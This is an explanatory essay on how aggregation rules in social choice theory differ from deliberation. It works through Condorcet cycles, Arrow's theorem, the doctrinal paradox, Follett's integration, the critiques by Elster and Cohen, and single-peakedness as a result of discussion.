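# Deliberation versus voting: what rules for combining fixed positions leave out

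## Aggregation rules, agendas and deliberation: the basic ideas

Groups make decisions in two broad ways. Members can register the positions they already hold and let a procedure combine them, as voters do in an election. Or they can talk first, giving each other reasons until their positions, and sometimes the options themselves, have changed. Social choice theory, a field shared by economists, political scientists and philosophers, uses mathematical models to study how positions are combined. Theorists of deliberative democracy argue that democratic decisions need reasoned discussion among equals as well as voting. The two groups of theorists paid each other little attention until the 1990s, according to *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* by the philosopher Christian List (2017). Whether combining positions can ever amount to deliberation, or is always a kind of voting, depends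 on exactly what each procedure does, and social choice theorists have precisely defined what it means to combine positions.

### Profiles, agendas and rules

A *position* is whatever a member holds before the group decides. It may be a ranking of options, a yes or no on a proposition, or a criteria set, meaning the criteria a member treats as relevant to the decision. *Questions as cognitive filters* (Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2025) calls a criteria set an "interrogative agenda". A *profile* is the list of all members' positions. The *agenda* is the set of options or propositions up for decision. An *aggregation rule* is a function that takes a profile and returns one group decision, ranking or set of judgments.

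Suppose a committee of three chooses between two options, x and y. If the first two members vote for x and the third for y, the profile is ⟨x, x, y⟩. Majority rule picks the option with more votes, here x, and returns a tie when the votes split equally. Three voters who must each pick one of two options can produce eight profiles, and an aggregation rule is any table that assigns an outcome to each. With three possible outcomes (x, y or a tie), the counting formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives 3⁸, or 6,561, rules for this committee. Most of them are unreasonable, such as the rule that makes the first member a dictator or the one that always picks the option with fewer votes.

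In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four requirements. The rule must work for every possible combination of votes, treat all voters alike and treat both options alike. It must also respond positively to votes, meaning that a voter who switches to an option never hurts it and breaks any tie in its favour.

This definition of a rule is narrower than the everyday one. A rule is the table itself, for one fixed group and one fixed decision problem, so majority rule among two people is strictly a different rule from majority rule among three. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry acknowledges that this definition has a drawback, since the table alone gives little guidance on how to go from three options to four.

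### Condorcet's paradox and Arrow's theorem

With three options majority rule runs into trouble, as the Marquis de Condorcet found in 1785. Suppose three voters rank A, B and C like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, and voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, yet voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle, in which every option loses to another in a pairwise majority vote. The group has no Condorcet winner, an option that no other option beats in such a vote, although each voter's own ranking is coherent.

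A committee that votes on pairs in sequence will still get a result, but the result depends on the order of the votes. If A faces B first and the winner then faces C, C wins. If B faces C first, A wins in the end, and if A faces C first, B does. The economist Kenneth Arrow remarked in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) that legislatures settle matters in much this way. He saw the pattern in the US Congress of his day, which was choosing among no federal aid to schools, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

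If every ranking is equally likely, cycles become more probable as the numbers of voters and options grow. But List calls this a "knife-edge" result, because even slight systematic departures from equal likelihood can push the probability towards zero in a large electorate. Several studies also suggest that cycles are rare in practice.

Arrow's own question was whether some cleverer rule could avoid the problem altogether. In the form now standard, his theorem concerns rules that turn members' rankings into a group ranking, and it sets five conditions:

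- The rule works for every combination of rankings that members might hold.
- Its output is a proper ranking, perhaps with ties but never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how members rank those two.
- No member is a dictator, whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.

Majority rule meets all five conditions when there are two options, but no rule meets them all when there are three or more. Arrow's 1950 article has a slightly different list, from which he derived the unanimity condition. The political scientist William Riker took the theorem to undermine the idea of a "will of the people". Most social choice theorists now read it more mildly, as proof that no rule has every desirable property and that people have to choose which to give up.

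In Arrow's framework, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the problem of finding a rule arises only once somebody has fixed the options and the people. This matters for the dispute about deliberation. The requirement that a rule work for every combination of rankings covers only preferences over that fixed set of options. Three people ranking three options, with ties allowed, can produce 2,197 profiles, and the rule must handle all of them, but it need not handle a fourth option.

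The condition about pairs of options causes more confusion, and Arrow contributed to it. He motivated the condition with an election in which a candidate dies after voters have filed their rankings, and argued that the result among the survivors should not depend on where voters had placed the dead candidate. In that story the agenda shrinks while voters' preferences stay the same, whereas the formal condition holds the options fixed and compares two profiles of preferences over them. Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused two different conditions, and others have defended Arrow, but on either reading the story involves an option leaving a known list, not someone thinking of a new candidate.

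### When the positions include reasons

A ranking does not show why a member holds it, so a critic might suspect that aggregation differs from deliberation only because the rule receives too little information. Judgment aggregation, the study of rules that combine yes or no judgments on logically connected propositions, provides a way to test this. Here the agenda is a set of propositions and their negations, and some of them can be reasons for others.

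The standard example is a court of three judges in a contract case. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if two premises are true: the defendant had a contractual obligation not to do a certain thing, and did it anyway.

| | Obligation? | Did the act? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

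Even when each judge on a court applies the law correctly, majorities can accept both premises of a case and reject the conclusion that follows from them. This is called the discursive dilemma or, in its legal form, the "doctrinal paradox", a name that the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager recall in *The Many as One* (2004) having given it in earlier work. The court would find liability if it voted on the premises and deduced the result, but not if it voted on liability directly.

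The dilemma is closely related to Condorcet's cycle. Rewriting each voter's ranking as yes or no answers to "A is preferable to B", "B is preferable to C" and "A is preferable to C" gives a table with the same structure as the judges' table. List and Philip Pettit proved a counterpart to Arrow's theorem in 2002. If an agenda contains two independent propositions and their conjunction, no rule can do all of the following: accept every profile of coherent judgments, return coherent and complete group judgments, treat members alike, and decide every proposition by the same pattern of support.

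Voting on the premises looks more like deliberation because the group's verdict then follows from reasons the group has accepted, and Pettit argues for it on such grounds. But List points out that both methods are still aggregation rules and that neither needs any discussion beforehand. Richer positions therefore give a rule more to combine, including reasons, even if nobody has discussed those reasons with anyone else.

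Perhaps a group should sometimes count its members' conclusions without examining their reasons. Kornhauser and Sager describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia wants the bistro and Lisa wants ribs, each because she thinks the food is better there. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but cares only about convenience, so she wants the bistro, which is round the corner. Two of the three therefore want the bistro. But if they vote first on which criterion should count, they choose quality, and if they then vote on which food is better, they choose ribs. Kornhauser and Sager think it would be bizarre to overrule Jane like this. They argue that people have the last word on their own preferences, whereas a judgment, such as whether a contract was valid, is right or wrong by a standard outside the person who makes it. How much a group loses by counting only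 conclusions may therefore depend on whether it is combining preferences or judgments.

### Deliberation, and three procedures

Definitions of deliberation vary much more than definitions of aggregation. Some describe an ideal, such as the "ideal speech situation" associated with Jürgen Habermas, in which power has no influence on the discussion. Others count any talk before a vote, including bargaining and self-interested talk. List's fairly realistic working definition is a communicative procedure, usually held before a collective decision, whose design promotes "substantive, balanced, and civil discussion". Discussion is substantive if it deals with the options and the reasons for and against them, which may include personal experience. It is balanced if it includes different perspectives and arguments, and civil if it is respectful.

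This defines a setting and leaves open how people behave in it, so a well-designed meeting counts as deliberation even if no one changes position. List also leaves agreement out of the definition, since real discussions seldom end in unanimity and requiring it would make deliberation very rare. The Quakers are the usual example of an organisation that does decide by consensus. The definition also refers to "the options" as though they had already been identified when discussion starts, which List does not dwell on.

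List then distinguishes three procedures.

In the pure aggregative model, members vote without deliberating. An aggregation rule $f$ takes the positions they bring, $P_1, \dots, P_n$, and returns the decision $f(P_1, \dots, P_n)$.

In the pure deliberative model, participants start with the same positions and reach a decision through discussion alone, by consensus or compromise, without using an aggregation rule.

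In the mixed model, members deliberate and then vote. They enter with positions $P_1, \dots, P_n$ and leave the discussion with positions $P^*_1, \dots, P^*_n$, which may differ from the original ones. The rule then applies to the later positions, giving the decision $f(P^*_1, \dots, P^*_n)$. List considers this the realistic model because he does not expect discussion to remove the need for a vote.

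In a talk-then-vote procedure, the function $f$ describes only the final vote, so how $P$ changed into $P^*$ before the vote is left unexplained.

### Two questions in one

The criticism that aggregation is only a kind of voting conflates two questions that can have different answers.

Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) takes individual values "as data", assuming that the decision process, including any discussion, does not change them. Arrow acknowledged that some economists thought this assumption unreal. His reason for making it was that if the method of choosing can itself change what people value, it becomes much harder to say what makes one method better than another.

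The example of the three judges shows what the assumption excludes. Suppose they talk, and Judge 1 persuades Judge 2 that there was an obligation. Judge 2 now answers yes to every question, so the majority finds the defendant liable and its judgments are consistent. If instead Judge 2 persuades Judge 1 that there was no obligation, all three judges reject liability, and the majority judgments are again consistent. The judges start from the same profile and vote by the same rule in both cases, but they reach opposite verdicts. A function returns one output for each input, so no function of the starting positions alone can produce both verdicts. A modeller could reply that the input left out too much, and that a fuller description of the judges would have determined who persuades whom. Much of the disagreement is about whether that reply works.

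Arrow's framework takes the agenda as given, but it can represent some options that appear during discussion. Arrow assumed a basic set of all the alternatives that could conceivably come up, of which only some are available on any given occasion. The group ranks the whole set once and then picks the highest-ranked available option. An option that becomes available later causes no problem if it was in the basic set and members had ranked it. The framework cannot represent an option outside that set, because no profile of members' rankings includes it.

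Even when members can rank the new option straight away, the old rule may not determine a winner. Suppose 100 voters are choosing between x and z, and 66 prefer z, so majority rule picks z. Then someone proposes y, and nobody changes their mind about x and z. The full rankings, taken from an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, are x, y, z for 34 voters; y, z, x for 33; and z, y, x for 33. If the option with the most first places wins, the winner is x, which had just lost to z by 66 to 34. If the group votes on pairs, y wins, beating x by 66 to 34 and z by 67 to 33. Both methods are natural ways to extend majority rule, and with two options they are the same rule. Once y is proposed, the group has to choose between them, and its earlier practice doesn't settle which to use.

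Theorists hold three competing views on these questions. Some deliberative theorists hold that public discussion should change preferences rather than combine them. In the strongest version of this view, which Jon Elster summarised in 1986, rational discussion would make an aggregation rule unnecessary. Social choice theorists such as List, writing with John Dryzek, hold that deliberation prepares members for a vote because it can bring them closer to single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be placed on one line so that each member likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. Game theorists such as David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen treat deliberation as an exchange of private information before a vote, among players who may gain by misleading one another.

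## The view that combining positions is not deliberating

An aggregation rule applies after members have settled on their positions. Some theorists of deliberative democracy think most of what matters in a group decision has already happened by then, or has failed to happen. The complaint is older than modern social choice theory. Mary Parker Follett, an American political thinker who later wrote about management, argued in *The New State* (1918) that people go to a committee meeting to create an idea that none of them brought. If they only wanted to state their own ideas or learn other people's, she wrote, they could send letters.

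### Follett and the library window

In her 1925 paper *Constructive Conflict*, Follett described three ways of dealing with conflict. One side can win, which she called domination. Each side can give up part of what it wants, which is compromise. Or the two sides can find a solution that satisfies both without either sacrificing anything, which she called integration.

Follett's example comes from a small room in the Harvard library, where another reader wanted the window open and she wanted it shut. They opened a window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. Follett did not regard this as a compromise, because both readers got what they really wanted. He wanted more air, and she wanted to keep the north wind from blowing straight at her.

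If the two readers had voted instead, one for open and one for shut, majority rule would have produced a tie. A coin toss would then have let one reader dominate, and leaving the window half open would have been a compromise that gave her some wind and him less air. The votes would not have shown that she wanted to avoid the wind and he wanted fresh air. Follett's advice was to bring a disagreement into the open and break each demand into its parts. Doing so in the library shows that the readers' aims were compatible even though their demands were not.

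Follett accepted that integration is sometimes impossible, as when two men want to marry the same woman. In her example of two library readers who disagreed about opening a window, the solution of opening one in the next room also depended on that room being empty. But she claimed that fewer conflicts are irreconcilable than people tend to think.

### The market and the forum

The social theorist Jon Elster made a related complaint about social choice theory. In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), he describes the theory as taking the people, the options and the preferences as given, and assuming that the preferences do not change during the political process. The decisive political act is then the secret vote, a private act that resembles a purchase.

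Elster thought that impossibility results such as Arrow's theorem came largely from restricting the input to rankings, which leave out how strongly people feel. His complaint does not rest on those results. He argued that even if theorists got round the restriction, two problems with given preferences would remain.

People may not vote for what they prefer, since a false ranking sometimes gets a voter a better result. The group may then end up with one outcome even though every member prefers another.

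The other problem is that people's real preferences may be a poor basis for a decision. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Under a rule that counts his preferences, going without grapes is no loss to him, although he dislikes them only because he cannot have them. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. Other preferences are objectionable for their content, such as spiteful ones, or the wish for something only a few people can have, like an income twice the average.

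These defects matter less in a market. When a purchase affects only the buyer, nobody else has grounds to object to the buyer's reasons. A vote affects other people, who may object if it was cast out of spite or resignation. Elster allowed that a social choice mechanism might work if people affected each other only by dumping garbage in one another's backyards. But politics also has to create justice, and he thought adding up preferences formed before any political discussion was the wrong way to do it.

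As an alternative, Elster presented Jürgen Habermas's theory in a form he admitted was stylised. The first of its two main premises is that people debating the common good cannot publicly defend a proposal just on the grounds that it benefits them, so they have to appeal to the common good, even if insincerely. The second, a psychological premise, is that people who keep arguing in these terms eventually come to care about the common good. Selfish wants would thus give way to reasoned and shared ones, and discussion would tend to end in unanimity.

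Elster largely sympathized with this theory, but he doubted that it worked so smoothly. A group that profits from a policy can often find an economic theory on which that policy is the only way to promote the common good, and its members may sincerely believe the theory. His example was the economics of the early Reagan administration. He also worried about how lip service would turn into conviction. People tend to bring their beliefs into line with what they say because the mismatch is uncomfortable, but a preference acquired this way is no more autonomous than the fox's. Habermas's theory requires people to change their minds because of the reasons they hear.

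### Reasons that others can accept

The most detailed description of the ideal comes from the philosopher Joshua Cohen. According to Cohen (1989), in *Deliberación y legitimidad democrática*, the Spanish version of an essay first published in English, a result is democratically legitimate if and only if it could be the object of a free and reasoned agreement among equals. He spells this out as an ideal procedure with four features:

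- Deliberation is free. No prior norm or authority binds the participants apart from the preconditions of deliberation itself, and they treat the fact that they reached a decision in this way as sufficient reason to act on it.
- It is reasoned. Participants must give reasons when they propose, support or criticise something, and they expect those reasons, rather than their power, to settle what happens to a proposal.
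- Participants are equal. Anyone may put an item on the agenda, suggest a solution or argue about one, and existing differences in wealth and power do not affect their chances of doing so.
- Its aim is consensus, meaning that participants look for reasons that will persuade everyone who is committed to acting on the result.

The requirement to give reasons separates this procedure most sharply from aggregation. A member's wanting something is enough for it to count in a vote, but not in Cohen's procedure, because other participants have different aims and no cause to treat someone else's wish as a reason for them. For example, nobody can defend a political demand by citing a desire to be as rich as possible, so a person who has that desire must look for a justification that others could accept. Cohen expects the search to change the desire itself, perhaps into a desire for whatever level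 of wealth fellow citizens would find acceptable.

Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson base their definition on the same requirement. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means* (2004), they write that votes and interest-group bargaining assert power or will, and that such assertions are a normal part of politics but still need a justification. They also insist that the reasoning take place in public, and contrast this with Rousseau's citizens, who reflect privately on what is right for society and then come to the assembly and vote.

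The French political theorist Bernard Manin held a version of this view that requires less conversation. In *On Legitimacy and Political Deliberation* (1987), he argued that a decision gets its legitimacy from the process in which people form their wills, not from the sum of wills they already have. In his later work, people do much of this thinking on their own. Niesen (2025), in *La délibération politique, by Bernard Manin*, a review of Manin's collected essays, describes a model that owes much to the assemblies of ancient Athens. Orators attack one another's proposals in front of an audience, without having to persuade each other. The listeners need not speak. They use the arguments they hear, including objections to views that had seemed obvious, to make up their own minds, and then they vote. Manin also valued such debates because arguing both for and against a decision treats the minority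 with respect.

Other theorists would say that this concedes too much. In *Democracy and Liberty*, a review of four books on liberal and democratic theory, Klosko warned deliberative democrats that Robert Goodin's proposals would remove deliberation between people, which Klosko considered the most distinctive element of the process.

In *Democratic Rule Must Be Reasoned*, a chapter of *Democratic Autonomy* (2002), the philosopher Henry Richardson argues that opposition to preference aggregation had narrowed deliberative theorists' vision by leading them to stress that dialogue changes preferences. Fear or fashion can change preferences too, so a change is not an achievement in itself. Richardson was more interested in whether citizens can reason together about what their policies are for. He writes in *Selected works in Political Philosophy*, summing up the book, that citizens must reach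 reasonable compromises through fair deliberation that aims at the truth. He distinguishes bare compromises, in which the parties keep their aims and bargain over means, from deep ones, in which they revise their aims. A deep compromise is in some ways closer to Follett's integration than to what she called compromise.

Between them, these writers give three independent arguments against treating aggregation as a full account of group decision, and some prove more than others.

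### Legitimacy and the forming of wills

Manin and Cohen both rely on an argument about legitimacy, which goes roughly like this:

1. A collective decision is legitimate only if members formed the wills behind it through free public reasoning among equals.
2. An aggregation rule takes wills that members have already formed, and it returns the same decision for the same wills however they came about.
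3. Therefore the use of an aggregation rule cannot by itself make a decision legitimate.

The second premise follows from the definition of a function. An example from Cohen shows why it might matter. He imagines Stoic slaves who see no prospect of freedom and deliberately train themselves to want to be good slaves, to suffer less frustration. If someone polled them on whether slavery should continue, they might support it unanimously. Arrow's unanimity condition would then require the group ranking to put slavery above freedom, just as it would for a unanimous group of free people. Few readers will think such a poll makes slavery legitimate.

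The first premise is harder to defend. The slaves' case makes it plausible that some ways of forming a will undermine a vote, but not that public discussion is the only good way. Someone might form a sound view by reading alone for a month. And someone who thinks legitimacy requires only equal votes, at least among free and informed citizens, can reject the premise without contradiction. Cohen concedes something close to this when he writes that, if fairness is the basic value, a system of bargaining in which every group has fair representation seems to reflect it just as well as public reasoning does. He responds by treating deliberation as a political ideal in its own right instead of deriving it from fairness. That makes his position coherent, but it gives readers who do not already share the ideal little reason to accept it.

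According to Elster, discussion can also make people's wills worse in several ways. Those who find time for political meetings are disproportionately privileged, and some may attend because they want power. Members of a group may reinforce one another's biases. Others drift towards what the majority seems to think, so Elster would trust a decision more if a minority had voted against it than if it had been unanimous. He also argues that a step towards the ideal need not be an improvement. According to the economic theory of the second best, a situation that meets more of the conditions for an optimum, but not all of them, may be no better than one that meets fewer. By analogy, a little discussion could be worse than none if it leads some people to put the common good first while the rest keep pursuing their own interests.

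So the first premise has to refer to discussion of a certain quality, and its defenders need a way to tell when a real discussion is good enough. Cohen's ideal procedure is meant as a model for institutions to imitate as far as they can, so it gives them something to aim for but doesn't set a minimum standard.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is only about what a rule can do by itself. It counts against the pure aggregative model, in which members vote without talking, but not against a procedure in which members talk and then vote, since the rule then combines wills that discussion has helped to form. Social choice theorists similarly reply that preferences need to be "given" only when the vote takes place and can change before then.

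Cohen also uses the argument to answer William Riker. Riker held that majority rule is so unstable that institutional constraints, such as the order in which options come up for a vote, determine the result instead of voters' preferences, and so "self-government" means being governed by institutions. Cohen objects that this treats preferences as existing independently of institutions. If the relevant preferences are the ones people can express in free deliberation, then the institutions that make deliberation possible help to form those preferences and are not an outside constraint on them. This is a good answer to the charge that institutions are alien to the popular will, but it is weaker on majority cycles. Cohen says only that it is unclear whether instability would remain serious enough to make self-government an empty ideal, and he gives no reason why preferences formed in discussion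 could not produce a cycle.

### Two committees with the same votes

The next argument is about mistakes, and it doesn't depend on any theory of legitimacy. Suppose two towns each have a committee of three that has to decide whether to close a footbridge. In both towns the first two members vote to close it and the third votes to keep it open, for the following reasons.

| | Members 1 and 2: close it | Member 3: keep it open |
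|---|---|---|
| Northtown | An engineer's report found a dangerous crack in the bridge | The detour along the main road is more dangerous than the crack |
| Southtown | An engineer's report found a dangerous crack in the bridge | The report is about a different bridge |

In Southtown, Member 3 is right. The first two members picked up the wrong report. The profile is ⟨close, close, open⟩ in both towns, so majority rule closes both bridges by 2 to 1.

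When the committees talk, they reach different results. In Northtown the members weigh the crack against the detour and nobody switches, so the bridge closes. In Southtown, Member 3 points to the name on the front page of the report, the others see their error, and the profile becomes ⟨open, open, open⟩. No other rule could have produced both results, because the original votes were the same in both towns. A rule that returned "open" for ⟨close, close, open⟩ would match the result of the discussion in Southtown but not in Northtown. In the earlier example of the three judges, one group could reach opposite verdicts depending on who persuaded whom. Here the committees differ before anyone speaks, but the difference does not appear in their votes.

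Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A rule whose only input is members' verdicts must return the same decision for two committees with the same verdicts.
2. Two committees can have the same verdicts although one majority rests on a mistake that discussion would expose and the other does not.
3. Exposing the mistake would change the decision of one committee and leave the other's as it was.
4. Therefore no rule whose only input is verdicts can match the result of discussion in every case.

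This is valid, and cases like Southtown are surely common. The mistaken members would also have reason to welcome the correction. On Manin's account, as Niesen explains it, people would want to change their minds if a lack of deliberation had led them to neglect evidence against their preferred position.

But the argument may show only that the rule needs more input. Each member could also answer the question "Is the report about our bridge?" Northtown's answers would be ⟨yes, yes, yes⟩ and Southtown's would be ⟨yes, yes, no⟩. The two committees would then have different profiles, so a rule could treat them differently. Judgment aggregation allows such inputs.

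The extra input does not help much here if the group still decides by majority. Southtown's committee accepts by 2 to 1 that the report is about its bridge, and all three members may agree that a bridge with such a crack should close, so a vote on the premises closes the bridge again. This makes the committee's mistake explicit but does not correct it. The name on the report's front page would correct it. A modeller could include the report itself in the input, along with instructions for checking which bridge it describes, and a function could then return the right answer for both towns. The argument therefore defeats every rule that works from verdicts alone, but not aggregation in general. It also shows that the name on the report has to enter the procedure somehow, and in the example only Member 3 had noticed it.

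Cohen would probably not be satisfied with a rule that got both towns right. In his ideal procedure, participants may reject a proposal that nobody has defended with acceptable reasons, even if somebody could have. A correct answer that nobody gave reasons for would therefore still lack something he values. But this objection rests on the argument about legitimacy, so someone who cares only about avoiding mistakes need not accept it.

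Discussion also might not expose the mistake. Facing two confident colleagues, Southtown's third member might decide that he had misread the report, and all three would then wrongly vote for closing. Elster cites Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s as evidence of how strong this pressure can be. A secret ballot would not help if the third member had really changed his mind. Elster adds that when people decide privately, their separate errors may partly cancel out in the count, whereas errors that spread through a group do not. In Southtown the first two members made the same error from the same source, so their errors could not cancel out, though errors might in other cases. Only evidence can settle whether discussion removes more errors than it spreads.

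### Options outside the agenda

Follett's window example leads to an argument that holds however rich the rule's input is. Let X be the agenda. An aggregation rule for X assigns to every profile an option in X, a tie between such options, or a ranking of them. The first premise, which is true by definition, is that such a rule never returns an option outside X. The second premise is that discussions sometimes end with the choice of an option that was not on the agenda when they began. So no aggregation rule for the original agenda can return the option chosen in those discussions.

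In the library example, X contains "open this window" and "shut this window". Two readers can produce four profiles, and a rule may assign either option or a tie to each, so no rule can return "open the window next door". Recording how strongly each reader feels, or that one dislikes the wind and the other wants air, would not change that as long as the outputs still have to come from X. In the bridge example, a modeller could repair the rule by adding to its input, but here the modeller has to change the set of possible outputs.

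Elster lists a given set of options among the assumptions of social choice theory, and notes that this assumption leaves agenda manipulation out of consideration. Cohen divides deliberation into deciding on an agenda, proposing solutions with reasons, and settling on one of them, and he lets any participant contribute at each stage. An aggregation rule for a fixed agenda covers only the last stage.

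The conclusion is hard to dispute, because one premise is a definition and the library is an instance of the other. How much it matters is less clear. One reply is that a group can add an option to the agenda and then apply a rule to the larger agenda, although something other than the original rule must have supplied that option.

The argument also does not give a general test for telling deliberation from voting, because proposing new options is neither necessary nor sufficient for deliberation. A jury that can only convict or acquit may deliberate for a week without adding an option, and one of the readers in Follett's example could have thought of opening the window in the next room without speaking to anyone. Talking brought out why each reader cared about the window. They then knew they needed air that did not blow directly on Follett, and the next room became an obvious place to try.

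Some kinds of discussion are more likely than others to have this effect. Manin's ideal of debate gives a large role to the devil's advocate, whose job is to find defects in a proposal, not to offer an alternative. As Niesen remarks, Manin does not take up the idea that conversation not aimed at a decision might produce creative contributions. An Athenian-style debate on the library window would have shown that one option was draughty and the other stuffy. That might have led a listener to think of other rooms, but the listeners' task would have been to vote on the motion. The closed-agenda argument therefore gives more support to the discussions that Follett and Cohen describe, in which people who hear the objections can also make new proposals.

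### When discussion ends without agreement

None of these arguments establishes the most ambitious claim in this tradition, that rational discussion could make voting unnecessary. Elster objects that discussions always have a time limit, often a stricter one when the issue is important, and that people will usually still disagree when time runs out. The group then needs some way to combine the remaining positions, so in his view the transformation of preferences can supplement aggregation but never replace it. His objection does not depend on whether people with unlimited time might still disagree about ultimate values. List agrees with him on this point.

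Most deliberative theorists accept that deliberation may have to end in a vote. Cohen writes that even ideal conditions do not guarantee a consensus, and that without one, people must vote under some form of majority rule. He argues that deliberation still differs from aggregation, because people who have been looking for reasons that would persuade everyone will probably vote differently from people who have not. He does not test this prediction about behaviour in his essay.

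Gutmann and Thompson do not expect deliberation to usually produce agreement. They hold that a decision binds everyone for a time but stays open to challenge, and that people who lose are more likely to accept it if they have a chance of reversing it later. They give the example of the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They think the debate was poor and that no amount of deliberation would have prevented the war. But the administration had publicly given reasons for the invasion, such as the threat of weapons of mass destruction, so critics could keep examining those reasons afterwards. A bare count of votes would have left them with less to examine. Gutmann and Thompson also allow bargaining and even secret operations, if someone justifies using these methods in a deliberative process at some point. By the same standard, a group with good reasons to settle a matter by vote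 without discussion could do so.

Deliberative theory has offered little of its own on which rule to use when discussion ends. In 1987 Manin defended majority rule by arguing that when most people approve a proposal, the arguments for it have proved stronger than the arguments against it. Niesen points out that "strength" in this sense is an empirical matter with no connection to being right, and asks how it could then make a decision legitimate. Manin later gave up the general claim and held that the choice of majority rule depends on the purpose of deliberation in a given setting. With more than two options, the group must also choose between counting first places and voting on pairs, and prior discussion removes that choice only if it changes the rankings enough for the two methods to agree.

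A defensible version of the view is therefore weaker than the theory Elster attributed to Habermas. A critic can fairly call a procedure that only combines existing positions a kind of voting, however detailed those positions are, but a final vote does not by itself make a procedure non-deliberative. Cohen's procedure may end by applying an ordinary aggregation rule to the positions members hold after discussion, and it is deliberative because of that discussion.

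## The view that deliberation prepares a vote

Social choice theorists can accept most of the case for discussion and still use aggregation rules, since a rule needs fixed positions only at the moment of decision. In *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation*, Bradley (2007) argues that theorists who take positions as given can agree that inquiry and discussion matter. They assume only that both have ended and that people still disagree.

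Bradley points out that a vote then produces a different kind of consensus than a successful discussion would. After a successful discussion, people hold the agreed view themselves, whereas voters accept the result because they accept the method, and the losers can still think the result is wrong. A group that has run out of time can reach only this second kind of consensus.

Bradley also raises a difficulty for his own side, which is that people may change their positions once they know what others think. Suppose Alice has tried several restaurants and tells Bob how she ranks them. Bob might change his own ranking because he wants to take her somewhere she will enjoy, because he knows she cares only about price and infers which places are cheap, or because he trusts her taste. When everyone in a group announces a position, nearly everyone gets evidence of this sort, and a rational person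 takes all the available evidence into account. The revisions are then evidence too, so if Ann knows that Bob is a good judge of Cara's reliability and sees him move towards Cara's view, she has a reason to move as well. In practice people stop revising at some point, but Bradley sees no reason in principle why they must.

So a theorist cannot require members to be rational in this sense and also assume that their positions are settled once they are listed. This is a problem for voting without discussion, because the rule would combine positions that members would give up if they saw the list. It is less of a problem when members discuss before voting, although the result may still depend on when the discussion stops.

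### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

If discussion only replaces one set of conflicting rankings with another, the final vote can still produce majority cycles and is still subject to Arrow's theorem. According to List, the political theorist van Mill made this point in 1996, arguing that people could come out of a sufficiently open discussion with any combination of preferences. Social choice theorists therefore need a reason to expect discussion to make positions easier to combine.

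The political theorist David Miller (1992) argued that discussion tends to produce single-peaked preferences. Building on this idea, John Dryzek and Christian List's *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003) argues that deliberation can promote the conditions under which democratic choice is meaningful. On this view, people may leave a discussion still disagreeing about what to do but agreeing about what their disagreement is about, which List calls "meta-agreement".

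*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) explains the process with a choice between energy sources. First, people notice that some sources are cheap but dirty and others clean but expensive, so they come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. Next, they learn where each source falls on a scale from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive, with coal at one end, wind at the other, and natural gas in between. Finally, each person decides which point on the scale is best and likes the other sources less the further they are from it.

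Three voters show what this can do to a cycle.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | coal, gas, wind | coal, gas, wind |
| Voter 2 | gas, wind, coal | gas, wind, coal |
| Voter 3 | wind, coal, gas | wind, gas, coal |

Before the discussion, majorities prefer coal to gas, gas to wind, and wind to coal. Suppose Voter 3 wants clean energy and ranked gas last because they thought it was as dirty as coal and cost more. When Voter 3 learns that gas is cleaner than coal, they move it up to second place. Gas now beats coal with the votes of Voters 2 and 3, and beats wind with the votes of Voters 1 and 2. The cycle is gone, although each voter has kept the same favourite and the three favourites are all different.

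With three options on a line, a strict ranking is single-peaked unless it puts the middle option last. In the cycle, each option comes last for one of the three voters, so none can be the middle option and no line fits all three rankings. After the discussion nobody puts gas last, so a line with gas in the middle fits everyone's ranking.

The winner is the favourite of Voter 2, who is the median voter on the line from coal to wind. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median voter's favourite beats every other option whenever there is an odd number of voters and their rankings are all single-peaked on the same line. Let M be the median voter's favourite. Voters whose favourite is M or lies to its right all prefer M to any option on its left, because M is either their favourite or lies between that option and their favourite. These voters are a majority, since they include the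 median voter and everyone to the median voter's right. The same argument works for any option to the right of M.

If only single-peaked profiles are allowed, majority rule meets all of Arrow's other conditions, at least with an odd number of voters. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that it also gives people no reason to vote dishonestly. A voter whose favourite is left of the median can move the median only by claiming a favourite to the right of it, which makes the result worse for that voter.

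This view gives up Arrow's requirement that a rule should work for every combination of rankings. Bradley describes a way to make this look reasonable. A deliberative theorist can let people bring any view to the discussion, yet deny that every combination of views could remain after a rational discussion. In the talk-then-vote procedure, this would restrict only the positions $P^*$ that come out of the discussion, not the positions $P$ that go into it.

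Critics doubt that many issues fit on one line. Voter 3 might have put gas last because the country mines its own coal but imports its gas, and facts about emissions do not address that concern. If Voter 3 keeps the original ranking, the cycle remains, but it would be odd to say that Voter 3 had deliberated badly. Security of supply is a second dimension of the issue, and a discussion that got everyone to ignore it would remove the cycle without improving the decision.

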